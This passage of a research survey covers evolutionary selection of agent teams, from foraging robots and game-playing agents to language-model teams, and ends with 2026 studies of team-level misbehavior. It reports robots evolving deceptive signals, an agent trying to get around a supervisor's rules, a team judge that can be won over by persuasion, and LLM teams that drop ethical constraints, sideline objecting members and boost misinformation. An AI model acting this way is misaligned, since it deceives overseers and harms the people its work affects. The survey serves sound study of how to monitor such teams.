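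The other three algorithms do not select within teams, and all of them produced teams that delivered a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. Team selection removed the reward for selfishness but was no better at finding good robots, and heterogeneous teams under it scored no better overall than those under individual selection.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the rewards partway through. For 300 generations, they evolved heterogeneous teams under individual selection and gave five points to each robot that pushed a large token. The robots learned to cooperate and delivered mostly large tokens. The researchers then gave one point to every team member for each large token instead. By generation 500, the robots preferred small tokens and the team's score had fallen. A large token earned the team ten points under both schemes, so changing how the points were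 divided was enough to reduce cooperation. Some cooperation survived, apparently because the robots' simple networks couldn't reliably tell large tokens from small ones.

### How far the robot results carry over

Waibel and colleagues call homogeneous teams a safe choice when a task doesn't require specialists and the developer can't tell how much cooperation it needs. They advise against using heterogeneous teams with team selection for such tasks. However, their algorithm for heterogeneous teams reshuffles the robots every generation, so the poor results of these teams don't show that copying heterogeneous teams intact would fail.

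*Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity to Coevolve Cooperative Agent Behavior* (Rollins and Schrum, 2017) studied a task that does benefit from specialists. Three predators chased two prey on a grid whose edges wrapped around, so the prey had no corners to get trapped in. In successful teams, one predator usually blocked the way while the others drove the prey toward it. Each predator came from a separate population, and the program tested every predator in ten randomly drawn teams.

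Predators with ordinary networks caught far fewer prey when the program scored them on team results than when it scored them individually. The likely cause was a flaw in the team score. It included both the number of prey caught and the average distance between predators and prey at the end of a trial, so a blocker that waited far away lowered the score. When the researchers gave each network two sets of outputs to switch between, predators caught nearly all the prey under every scoring method. They typically used one set for chasing and the other for blocking and herding.

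### When signals inform and when they mislead

Robots that evolve together can evolve ways to communicate. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed colonies of ten simulated robots in a three-meter square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time spent at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but a robot at the food that attracted others there could be crowded out, because only eight robots fit around the food.

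Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The researchers bred either from the best 20% of robots or from all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. For each of the four combinations, they evolved 20 separate lines of 100 colonies for 500 generations. They repeated the experiment with the blue lights disabled to test whether signaling helped.

| | Colony selection | Individual selection |
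|---|---|---|
| **Clones** | Informative signals, better foraging than without lights | Informative signals, better foraging than without lights |
| **Unrelated robots** | Informative signals, better foraging than without lights | Misleading signals, worse foraging than without lights |

Clones under colony selection evolved two opposite signaling systems. In 12 of the 20 lines, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signaling food worked better, averaging a score of about 260, compared with 197 for signaling poison. But no line switched systems during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have disrupted communication, so some lines were stuck with the worse system.

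The two mixed conditions, clones under individual selection and unrelated robots under colony selection, also produced informative signals, but their poison warnings were less reliable. Robots that used poison signals lit up only 18% and 24% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82% for clones under colony selection.

Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved deceptive signals. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 lines they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this happened in two stages. At first the robots flashed at random, and because they gathered around the food, there was more blue light there, so following it helped robots find food. Once most robots followed blue light, a robot could draw competitors away from the food by lighting up somewhere else. In another experiment, robots that the researchers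 forced to flash at random also evolved an attraction to blue light, which supports the first stage. The attraction was weakening by the end of the main experiment, as one would expect if the signal had become unreliable.

These results show that it is hard to monitor a team by its signals alone. Blue light meant food in some lines and poison in others, and in the deceptive lines it drew robots away from the food. An observer has to learn each line's signals separately, by watching when robots send them and how others respond.

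### Population-based training

The robots in these experiments didn't learn during their lifetimes, so any improvement came from selection. Population-based training combines selection with learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that control how a network learns, such as the size of each learning step. Each agent starts with its own network and hyperparameters, and the program then repeats four steps:

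1. Train each agent separately for a while, such as a few million steps of a game.
2. Compare the agents' recent scores.
3. Replace each agent in the bottom 20% with a copy of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%. The copy includes both the network and the hyperparameters.
4. Perturb the copy by multiplying each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, then resume training.

Other versions compare two agents at a time but follow the same cycle. On a set of 15 three-dimensional game levels, the best of 40 agents averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 agents with randomly chosen, fixed hyperparameters. Copying both networks and hyperparameters improved performance more than copying either alone.

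Because the copies include everything an agent has learned, a lucky discovery by one agent can spread quickly through the population. The researchers also drew a family tree of an entire training run, showing which agents descended from which.

The main weakness of population-based training is that it favors changes that raise the score soon. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate, which sets the size of each learning step. Good hand-designed schedules often keep the rate high for much of the training, even though lowering it would raise the score sooner. Population-based training tends to lower it early and can end up with a worse network. Small populations add to the problem because they soon lose variety. Jaderberg and colleagues got less reliable results with ten or fewer agents and recommend at least 20.

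### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind applied the method to Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams try to grab each other's flag and carry it to their own base. A player can tag an opponent to send it back to its base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents played two against two on maps that changed every game. They saw only the game's images and points, and had no separate channel for talking to each other.

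The population had 30 agents. For each training game, the program picked one agent at random, then three others, favoring those of similar skill, and randomly split the four into two teams. Each agent therefore played with many different partners.

The program estimated each agent's skill with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. It assumed that the strength of a team is the sum of its members' ratings. If B and R are the sums for the blue and the red team, the predicted probability that blue wins is:

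P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R) / 400))

To decide which agents to replace, the program periodically compared an agent with another from the population. It used their ratings to predict the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. If one agent is rated 1,100 and the other 1,000, the teams' total ratings differ by 200, and the stronger pair should win 76% of the time. If an agent's predicted chance of winning was below a set threshold, it copied the other agent's network and settings, with occasional random changes.

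The agents also inherited internal rewards. A win or a loss after five minutes gave them too little feedback to learn from, so each agent had a set of weights for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or seeing a teammate capture it. The agents learned from these internal rewards, while selection adjusted the weights according to who won. The weight for picking up the flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for captures by the other team doubled.

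### Team matches, individual survivors

This process scored agents in team matches but kept and copied them individually. Suppose one agent guards the base, another attacks, and the two win whenever they play together. The program raises both their ratings, and weaker agents may copy the guard or the attacker. But it never copies the two as a pair, and the next game may put two guards on the same team. A team's rating is just the sum of its members' ratings, so it doesn't account for how well two particular agents play together.

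The Capture the Flag agents are heterogeneous teams under individual selection, in the terms used for the foraging robots, and teammates share the same result. That combination worked poorly for the robots because a good robot could be stuck in a bad team. The Capture the Flag agents played about 450,000 games with changing partners, so the luck of getting good teammates largely averaged out. They also learned between rounds of selection, unlike the robots.

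Training with changing partners favors agents that can play with almost anyone. The Capture the Flag agents cooperated with teammates they had never met, including humans. A team that a developer copies intact isn't under this pressure, so the Capture the Flag evidence applies only indirectly to teams selected as wholes.

### Tactics and matches against humans

To find out which tactics the agents had developed, the researchers divided games into two-second segments and had a program sort these into 32 types of behavior. Some of these behaviors matched tactics that human players use. The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Halfway through training they often followed their teammates, but later mostly stopped. They defended their own base more often toward the end, as the penalty for opponents' captures grew.

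Forty people with experience of similar games played with and against the agents. Pairs of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. The agents reacted faster, and 80% of their tagging attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for humans. But they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their tagging accuracy to a human level.

Two professional game testers then tried to find weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, they won consistently after six hours of practice. They studied which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and coordinated closely to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. The agents had predictable habits that their overall win rate didn't show, and the testers needed practice on a fixed map to exploit them.

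### What the networks contained

The researchers also looked for information about the game inside the agents' networks. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has the flag or has recently seen its teammate, and asked each about five points in time. For each of the resulting 200 questions, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict the answer from the network's internal activity.

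Many of the answers were easy to predict. For example, a probe predicted whether both flags were lying away from their bases with a score of 91%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The score was 70% for an agent that had trained only against copies of itself. Information about the agent's own base appeared first in training, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by information about the teammate.

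Some facts were represented by single neurons. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread across the network after about 45,000 games and concentrated in a single neuron by about 200,000 games.

Nobody had trained the agents to represent these facts, so the probes show that an agent can learn useful information about a teammate just from playing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it to choose its actions. Each probe also examined one agent rather than the two as a team.

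### Simulated soccer

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used a similar method to train agents for two-against-two soccer. Each player had a simple round body with two fixed arms, and a match ended with the first goal or after 45 seconds. For each match, the program drew four agents at random from a population of 32. If an agent's expected win rate against another agent fell below 47%, the program replaced it with an altered copy of that other agent. As in Capture the Flag, the program rated and copied individual agents.

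The agents received rewards for scoring, moving toward the ball and moving the ball toward the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. None of these rewarded passing. Selection adjusted their weights according to match results, and the weight for moving toward the ball soon fell. At first the agents all chased the ball, but later they spread out and began to pass. Passes of more than ten meters became as frequent as interceptions over the same distance.

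The researchers also set up a situation where passing was clearly the better choice. One player had the ball, with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to the left or right. They ran 100 trials for each teammate position. With the teammate on one side, an early version of an agent made no passes and opponents intercepted the ball 100 times, while a later version made 76 passes, with 24 interceptions. With the teammate on the other side, the early version made 31 passes, with 90 interceptions, and the later version made 56, with 27.

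To test whether agents took their teammates into account, Liu and colleagues changed parts of what an agent observed and measured how much its choice of actions changed. The ball's position mattered most. As training went on, the teammate's position came to matter more than either opponent's. Unlike the linear probes, this test shows that the information affected what the agent did. But the researchers could apply it only to agents without memory, because changing one observation doesn't change what an agent remembers from earlier ones.

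The study also found a problem with ranking agents by a single number. Among ten previously trained agents, agent A usually won or drew against B, B against C, and C against A. Elo ratings placed B first and A fifth, and predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time, but A won or drew 59.7% of their matches. A selection process that relies on such ratings could discard an agent that is good at beating the top-ranked one.

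### Selecting a shared reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used selection based on a whole group's results. They used two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean polluted water, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow only if enough other apples remain nearby, so quickly picking them all ruins the supply. In both games, each agent gains from selfish behavior that leaves the group worse off.

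Wang and colleagues divided each agent into two parts. A policy network chose the agent's actions, and a small reward network gave the agent extra rewards based on how many apples each of the five players had recently collected. The two kinds of network evolved in separate populations. For each game, the program drew five policy networks and one reward network, which all five agents shared. A policy network's fitness was its own agent's return, while a reward network's fitness was the total return of the group.

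Standard population-based training, without reward networks, failed in both games: the group's total fell to about zero in Cleanup and to about 400 in Harvest, the total agents get there if they all pick apples as fast as they can. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected on that agent's return, didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. With a shared reward network selected on the group's total, the agents overcame both dilemmas and did about as well as agents with a hand-designed reward from an earlier study.

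Individual reward networks also worked if the program grouped cooperative agents with one another. Cooperators then mostly benefit other cooperators, which is the same effect that relatedness has in Hamilton's rule. But grouping agents this way requires a reliable measure of who cooperates, such as the time each agent spends cleaning, and many tasks have no such measure.

The reward network, which the program selected at the group level, is unusually easy to inspect because it has only 14 adjustable numbers. Wang and colleagues interpret the network evolved for Cleanup as mainly rewarding agents when others do well. The network for Harvest was more complex and had two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps to discourage agents from taking too many apples. The policy networks that turned these rewards into behavior were much larger, and the reward network doesn't explain everything they did.

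The method doesn't preserve whole teams either. Policy networks constantly switch between reward networks, so Wang and colleagues don't consider the method a standard case of multilevel selection. They compare the shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread independently of the individuals who follow it. Their agents also had exact data on every other agent's earnings. In practice, agents may have to rely on what others report, and Wang and colleagues suggest studying noisy signals and deception next.

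## How teams of language-model agents are evolved

The robots and game players evolved through changes to their neural networks, but developers usually evolve teams of language-model agents by changing the text and code around the models and leaving the networks fixed. This is much cheaper than training and works even with models that developers can only rent.

The changes also come about differently. The robot experiments flipped bits at random, and selection kept the few flips that helped. In the newer systems, a language model usually reads the record of what a team did, looks for what went wrong and writes an edit to fix it. Several of the systems below use only such edits and have no rival teams.

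### What can change

*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the program mentioned earlier that improves a pool of team configurations. Each configuration specifies a model, a prompt and a set of tools for each agent. It also includes a graph that determines which agents get the task, whose output each agent receives and which agents deliver the answer. Changing any of these produces a new variant.

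Other systems also change what agents remember, including notes on past tasks, reusable skills, profiles of teammates and rules for the whole team. All of this reaches the model as text, so a stored note can alter an agent's behavior as much as a new prompt can.

### Breeding complete teams

For each new task, EvoMAS picks several promising teams from its pool, adapts them to the task and runs them. It then gives each team a score:

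score = judge's rating − β × (tokens + 1,000 × seconds)

The judge is a language model that rates the team's answer and its working. Tokens are the units of text the team's models process, and β sets how heavily token use counts. The program then creates new teams one at a time. A mutation changes one kind of component, such as the prompts. A crossover takes the message routes from one parent and combines the agents of both parents. After a set number of steps, the highest-scoring team does the task and joins the pool.

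This is team selection in the strict sense because whole teams compete on their joint results. However, the judge doesn't know the correct answer, so a team can win by convincing the judge even if its answer is wrong.

EvoMAS solved 58.7% of a set of difficult reasoning problems, compared with 48.2% for an earlier method that evolves agents individually. With the same model in every role, EvoMAS reached 52.8% at best, so more than half of its lead came from letting the search choose a different model for each role.

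Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, kept the same three models throughout and evolved only their discussion strategy. Each strategy divides the discussion into phases and sets which models take part in each phase, their roles, the number of rounds, and whether the other models receive a summary.

The search started from 15 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, one member read the transcripts of earlier attempts and proposed up to three new strategies in each of six rounds, for a maximum of 270 across all the problems. The full team tried each strategy on its problem and, if it worked, on five others. The program kept up to ten strategies that complemented one another, so it could keep a strategy that solved a problem few others could over one that did better overall. On a new problem, the team runs all the strategies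 it has kept, and one member chooses among the answers.

On five tests in mathematics and physics, the team averaged 66.7%, while its best member averaged 48.8%. Counting a question as solved if any of the three members answered it correctly alone would have given a score of 59.0%, so the team found some answers that no member had found alone. A single model playing all the roles, with about the same amount of computation, scored 58.7%.

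### Revising one team after every task

Meta-Team, the system in *Evolve as a Team*, has only one team. After each training task, the agents receive the result, a diagnosis of any error and the record of their work. They then revise the team at three levels:

1. At the individual level, each agent reviews its own work, asks teammates for evidence if necessary, and edits its own instructions or skills.
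2. At the relational level, each pair of agents that exchanged messages rereads them. The two update their profiles of each other and their notes on how to work together.
3. At the team level, members send suggestions to the chair, the agent that leads the team. The chair can add or remove roles and rewrite the rules that all members share.

In one training task, a team of agents was given a spreadsheet of books and had to work out which one its owner had read most slowly, in words per day. One agent calculated the reading times from the file, and another looked up the word counts online. For some lesser-known books, the second agent found only estimates, but it didn't label them as estimates. The planner treated every number as exact and chose the wrong book.

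Each agent had done its part reasonably, so reviewing the agents individually didn't reveal the problem. At the relational level, the planner asked about a suspiciously high word count and learned that it was an estimate. The chair then added a rule that the team must give a source and a level of confidence for every number it gets from outside, and recheck doubtful numbers before relying on them.

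Across nine sets of test tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 before evolution to 62.7 after it, while a single agent scored 56.8. The gain over the original team was statistically significant on six of the nine. The researchers repeated the whole process three times on three of the test sets and got similar results each time. The individual level contributed most. Without it, scores fell by 5.4 points on a software test and 7.9 on a research test.

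Before saving a revision, the program checks its format, the consistency of the roles, the available tools and the budget. None of these checks compares the new team's results with the old team's, so a rule that helps with one task can stay in place and do harm later.

In *EvoTeam*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) moved Meta-Team from one kind of task to another and found that teams that had first evolved on other tasks did worse than teams that had evolved only on the new ones. For example, one inherited rule required the file-reading agent to report to the planner and then finish. This made sense for diagnosing a fault, but on a programming task the team could stop before writing any code.

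EvoTeam keeps a library of teams, each with its own rules for working together. For each task, a language model uses the teams' descriptions to select a suitable one, or assembles a new team. Agents keep their individual skills when they move between teams. EvoTeam revises teams after use but doesn't make them compete. After training on a mixture of tasks, EvoTeam averaged 59.6 on six measures, compared with 55.6 for Meta-Team. When the systems were trained separately for each benchmark, the averages were almost equal, at 58.9 and 58.3, so the main benefit seems to come from keeping the rules for different kinds of work separate.

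### How social conditions change an evolving team

In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) extended Meta-Team's loop into a system called AGORA. One addition is a *gate*, a test that a revised team must pass before it replaces the current one. Both teams attempt the same 20 problems, and the program undoes the revision only if the revised team does clearly worse. For example, if the current team solves ten problems, the revised team fails if it solves eight or fewer. The gate is lenient because the same team's results vary a lot from run to run. It removes some harmful changes but lets useless ones accumulate.

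The other addition is a choice of four sets of rules for how the members depend on one another:

| | Who chairs the team | Who can propose team changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | The same agent throughout | All members | Nobody, since all proposals take effect |
| **Collaboration** | The same agent throughout | All members | All members, through their reviews |
| **Conformity** | The same agent throughout | The chair | The chair alone |
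| **Competition** | The agent with the highest individual score | The chair | The chair, after reading reviews |

In the first condition, agents also skip the relational level. In all four conditions, the revised team still has to pass the gate.

Hwang and colleagues tested teams of only weak models, teams of only strong models, and teams with a strong model in the most critical role, such as web search, and weak models elsewhere. They tested each kind of team with three methods for improving individual agents: Meta-Team's self-review, a method that rewrites a document of skills, and one that stores memories and rates them by success. The tasks were web research, work on large codebases and questions about long documents. They ran all 27 combinations of team, method and task under each of the four conditions.

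Without any social structure, evolution raised the score by more than 4.3 points in only four of the 27 combinations and lowered it in 11. In 17 of the 27, the team did worse than a single strong agent evolved by the same method.

The best of the three social structures beat having none in 24 of the 27 combinations. But if the structures made no difference, the best of three results would still beat a single one about three-quarters of the time, or in about 20 of the 27. Counting every structure separately gives 45 wins, 33 losses and three ties. Social structure clearly matters in some teams, but these results don't show that adding a social structure usually helps.

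### Authority moves to one member

The largest effect was in web research, for a mixed team under competition whose agents learned by rewriting their skill documents. Its success rate was 74.2%, compared with 51.7% without a social structure and 49.2% for a strong agent that had evolved alone.

This team started with a weak planner as its chair, which passed subtasks to a strong web searcher. During evolution, the web searcher earned the highest score and became chair. It then did most of the work itself. The average number of active agents per task fell from 2.8 to 1.4, and the number of model calls from 47 to 19.

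The change of chair followed directly from the competition rule, but no rule required the others to withdraw. The other members also withdrew in a programming team where every agent used the same strong model and the chair never changed. Under conformity, this team's chair wrote a rule that it would write the code itself, and within two rounds it removed the developer. By the end, the chair was the only active agent. The team's success rate rose from 63.0% before evolution to 87.2%.

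Giving one member authority helps only if that member is capable. In the document task, competition made a weak agent the chair of a mixed team, which then scored 15.1%, compared with 21.5% without a social structure. Teammates are worth keeping if they relieve a bottleneck. When weak agents shared the reading of a large codebase, the team ran out of time in 5.4% of its runs, compared with 12.8% for a strong agent working alone.

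Hwang and colleagues argue that the remaining leader had learned from its teammates. It succeeded in 35 web-research runs where the same model, evolved alone, had failed, and it failed in five where that model had succeeded. But they ran evolution only once per condition, so part of this difference could be luck. The agents also shared servers and had 15 minutes per task. More active agents may have slowed one another down, which would favor teams whose members withdraw.

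A configuration file may still list a full team when one agent does nearly all the work, so anyone overseeing the team has to check which agents are active.

### A supervisor that redesigns the team

Cao and colleagues tested Evolving Agent Teams, their system with a supervising agent and a shared file system, mainly on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. For one kernel, used by the language model DeepSeek-V3, they compared speed with an expert-written version on 47 realistic workloads. At an equal budget, the evolving team's kernel ran at 0.74 times the expert version's speed, and the kernel from a single agent, Claude Code, ran at 0.51 times that speed. Each figure is the better of two runs. With a larger budget, the evolving team's kernel ran at 1.21 times the expert version's speed.

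Early in the work on this kernel, a lone agent kept giving up on the processor's fastest matrix-multiplication instructions because they were hard to use correctly. The supervisor added a Disciplinarian, which blocked any code that avoided these instructions and any update that made more than one change. The supervisor also had to stop an attempt to get around the rules. The next kernel used the instructions correctly, but its speed fell from 0.15 to 0.065. A process that ranked teams by speed would have discarded this team, but the supervisor kept the approach, and later teams built on it.

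Another change helped later teams use what earlier teams had found. The fourth team had recommended a way to use the fast instructions in a second part of the kernel, but only in its own report. The next three teams had access to the report but overlooked it. The supervisor added a Knowledge Integrator, which combined earlier findings into one plan, and required all later teams to read that plan. The speed rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 at first, but the recommended method worked in a separate test, and the next team built it into the kernel.

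Cao and colleagues also tried a fixed team of four specialists, which reached 0.31 in its only run, though the paper's introduction gives 0.55 for a fixed team of four. The specialists lost a lot of time to one error in how the program arranged data in memory. One agent knew the correct arrangement and another had written the faulty code, but neither compared the two.

### Sharing experience within a group

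Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe the group as the unit of evolution. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents that can modify their own code. In each round, it ranks all of them by this formula and selects the top two as parents:

score = performance × √novelty

Performance is the share of coding tasks that an agent solves. Novelty is its average distance from the four most similar agents in the archive. To calculate the distance between two agents, the program represents each as a list of ones and zeros for the tasks it solved and failed. If z₁ and z₂ are the two lists, the distance is:

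d = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| |z₂|)

The product z₁ · z₂ is the number of tasks that both agents solved, and |z| is the square root of the number that one agent solved. The distance is 0 if the agents solved the same tasks and 1 if they solved none in common. Suppose one agent solves 60% of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.16, while another solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.36. Their scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the weaker but more unusual agent ranks higher.

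The two parents then pool their experience, including past changes to their code and the record of a task that each failed. Each parent uses this pool to write an improved version of itself, which the program tests separately.

The two agents never work on a task together, and the pair has no score of its own. The program selects individuals and lets them learn from each other. To select groups, it would have to compare pairs, for example by how much their descendants improved when they pooled their experience.

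Sharing experience improved the results. With sharing, the best agent solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 56.7% for a method that produced the same number of agents but kept their experience separate. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the scores were 88.3% with sharing and 68.3% without. When the researchers inserted errors into agents' code, agents with a partner whose code was intact repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average, while agents working alone needed five.

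Sharing also makes lineages more complicated. The best agent had drawn on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the other method's best agent. A record that lists only one parent per agent would miss many of these influences.

### Which systems select whole teams

The table applies the three questions about variation, scoring and copying to each system.

| | What the process varies | What it scores | What it passes on | Does it select whole teams? |
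|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EvoMAS** | Models, prompts, tools and message routes | The team's answer and working, minus cost | Complete teams and notes on past searches | Yes |
| **Self-Organizing Agent Teams** | Roles and phases of discussion | The team's success on training problems | Discussion strategies | Yes, with the same models |
| **Meta-Team** | Instructions, skills, profiles, roles and shared rules | The team's result, as feedback | The revised team | No |
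| **AGORA** | The same components as Meta-Team, or memories | The team's result, as feedback and at the gate | The revised team, unless it is clearly worse | Only to reject harmful changes |
| **Evolving Agent Teams** | Roles, coordination and knowledge management | The speed of the kernel, as feedback | Code, lessons and design history | No |
| **EvoTeam** | Team membership, rules and skills | The team's result, as feedback | A library of teams and the agents' skills | No |
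| **Group-Evolving Agents** | Each agent's code | Each agent's performance and novelty | Individual agents and pooled experience | No, it selects individuals |

EvoMAS and Self-Organizing Agent Teams therefore use strict team selection, as do the two earlier examples, AgentBreeder and the Berkeley search that could raise its score by deleting agents. The other systems mostly redesign a team or combine what individuals have learned. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) also describes population-based methods and tree searches as the least adopted mechanisms for evolving teams.

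Redesigned teams can be easier to oversee than selected ones because a supervisor can record its reason for each change, though that reason may be wrong.

### When evolving a team doesn't help

A team usually makes several model calls for each step that a single agent takes, so it can score higher just by using more computation. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* by giving the team search and the single-agent search the same total number of calls. Their team had a planner, an executor that took the actions, and a critic, all running on the same small model. The team search changed one role's prompt at a time.

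On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, evolution raised a single agent's success rate by about ten percentage points, to 75.4%. The evolved team reached 76.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search left the prompts for the planner and the critic empty. Both still ran on default instructions but had little influence on the executor. Even when allowed two to three times as much computation, the team only matched the single agent. On a web-shopping test, evolution didn't improve the single agent, and the team scored lower, though this difference could also be due to chance.

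The researchers suggest two reasons. A team that makes three calls per step can try only a third as many variants on the same budget. And because all three roles used the same small model, the planner and the critic had little to add.

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that much of the complexity in automatically generated teams served no useful purpose. Teams designed by experts consistently outperformed them on one dataset and gave better results for their cost. The comparison covers automatic design in general, not only design by selection.

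Teams may have more to offer on long tasks with stronger models. Meta-Team's original, hand-designed team scored below a single agent on six of the nine test sets, but the evolved team outscored the single agent on all nine. The evolved team and the single agent had the same limits on time and cost, though not the same number of calls. In Evolving Agent Teams, the team's advantage depended on how much room for improvement was left. After spending $300 on one kernel, the team had made it 2.13 times as fast as the reference version, and a single agent had made it 1.65 times as fast. On a system that a team had already optimized heavily, each spent $200 and achieved almost the same further gain, 5.6% for the team and 4.7% for the single agent.

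How much a team improves on its best member also depends on the kind of task. Pappu and colleagues asked ten outside models to tell correct team solutions from incorrect ones. Across eight test sets, teams tended to improve more on their best member when these models recognized the correct solution more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A second team, which worked on knowledge and logic questions, produced at least one correct solution for 87.9% of the problems but chose a correct answer for only 72.8%, barely more than the 72.1% achieved by a single model playing all the roles.

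## Behavior that appears in the team but not in its members

*Team-level behavior* is behavior that a team shows but its members do not show when tested alone, so a developer who tests only the members will miss it. Three studies from 2026 compared language-model agents working alone with the same models working in groups. With most of the models, the groups gave more harmful business advice, cheated more or lied more. The researchers assembled these groups by hand rather than by selection, so the results show behavior that selection could act on, but not how selection would change it.

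### Telling team-level behavior from individual habits

Suppose the coding team speeds up a login page by removing a security check. This could happen in at least three ways:

- The coder removes slow checks in some of its jobs, with or without teammates. The team's behavior is then a sum of individual tendencies.
- The coder leaves checks alone when it works by itself, but removes them after reading that a teammate did so and had the work accepted. Company has triggered a tendency in one member.
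- The planner asks for a faster page without mentioning the check, the coder cuts the slowest step, and the tester measures only speed. The missing check is an outcome of divided work that no member chose.

A sum of individual tendencies is not team-level behavior, but it can look like it because a team has more chances to misbehave. If each of n members shows a behavior with probability p, and they don't influence each other, the probability that at least one of them shows it is:

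P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 7% chance of misbehaving, the chance that at least one does is 25% in a team of four and 69% in a team of 16. A large team may therefore misbehave far more often than a single agent without showing any behavior that its members don't show on their own.

To find out which explanation is right, a developer can change one thing about the team and run it again. The table shows what to expect from four such changes.

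| | Sum of individual tendencies | Tendency triggered by company | Outcome of divided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test each member alone** | Members misbehave often enough to explain the team's rate | Members rarely misbehave, unless the tester shows them their teammates' messages | Members handle the whole task properly |
| **Swap one member** | The rate changes by about that member's share | The behavior stops if the new member doesn't respond to the trigger | The behavior usually continues, because the new member gets the same narrow job |
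| **Change the message routes** | Little changes | The behavior stops if the trigger no longer reaches the member | The behavior may stop if someone now sees the whole task |
| **Wipe the shared record** | Little changes | The behavior stops if the record was the trigger, until something restores it | The behavior usually continues |

Real cases can mix these patterns, and the interventions need some care. Testing a member "alone" can mean giving it the whole task or only its usual part. A coder given the whole task may keep the security check but remove it when told only to speed up the page. Evaluators need both results to see that the division of work is responsible. Swapping a member reveals little if that member has stopped contributing, as happened in AGORA when one agent took over most of the work. Statistical measures of the information that members hold jointly can point to coordination,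 but they don't show what causes it.

### A consultancy that loses the ethical constraint

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers work.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan for a client. Each task was based on a US federal agency's action against a company, for example over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. Seven language models then graded the proposal for business value and for ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposal followed principles from Claude's constitution, the document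 that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

In the loan scenario, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers were often people from lower-income households and minority communities who extended their loans and paid late fees. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target these customers and instead proposed programs to improve their finances. The team proposed finding them by zip code and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

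The transcripts suggest two reasons for the difference. When a manager divided the work, constraints it left out of a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches just did those tasks. A single agent saw the whole request and always considered the ethics explicitly.

Objections also failed to reach the final proposal. Agents working on narrow tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then left the senders out of later emails. If an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it. In the loan scenario, the objections instead led the team to add a plan for documenting business reasons for its choices, which would help the bank defend itself against regulators.

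### A ranking that nobody checked against the goal

The other two tasks were software projects. In one, the team had to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The goal was to get as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5% of the recommendations, but false articles in the data tended to get more views. A project manager split the work among several coders, who approved each other's contributions.

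In one pair of runs, the single agent's program lowered the rank of articles that looked false, and 20% of its recommendations were misinformation. In the team, one agent wrote a document that listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, although it set the limit at 20% instead of 5%. Another agent wrote code that raised the rank of articles that looked false. Of the team's recommendations, 88% were misinformation, and the team got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent.

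This fits the pattern of divided work. Putting the most suspicious articles first would make sense in a list for human fact-checkers, and the document described the program as a misinformation detector as well as a recommender. But in another run, an agent did devise a strategy that maximized misinformation. It asked for approval from a teammate, who agreed despite having written a more balanced ranking. A review by a second agent therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has compared the work with the original goal.

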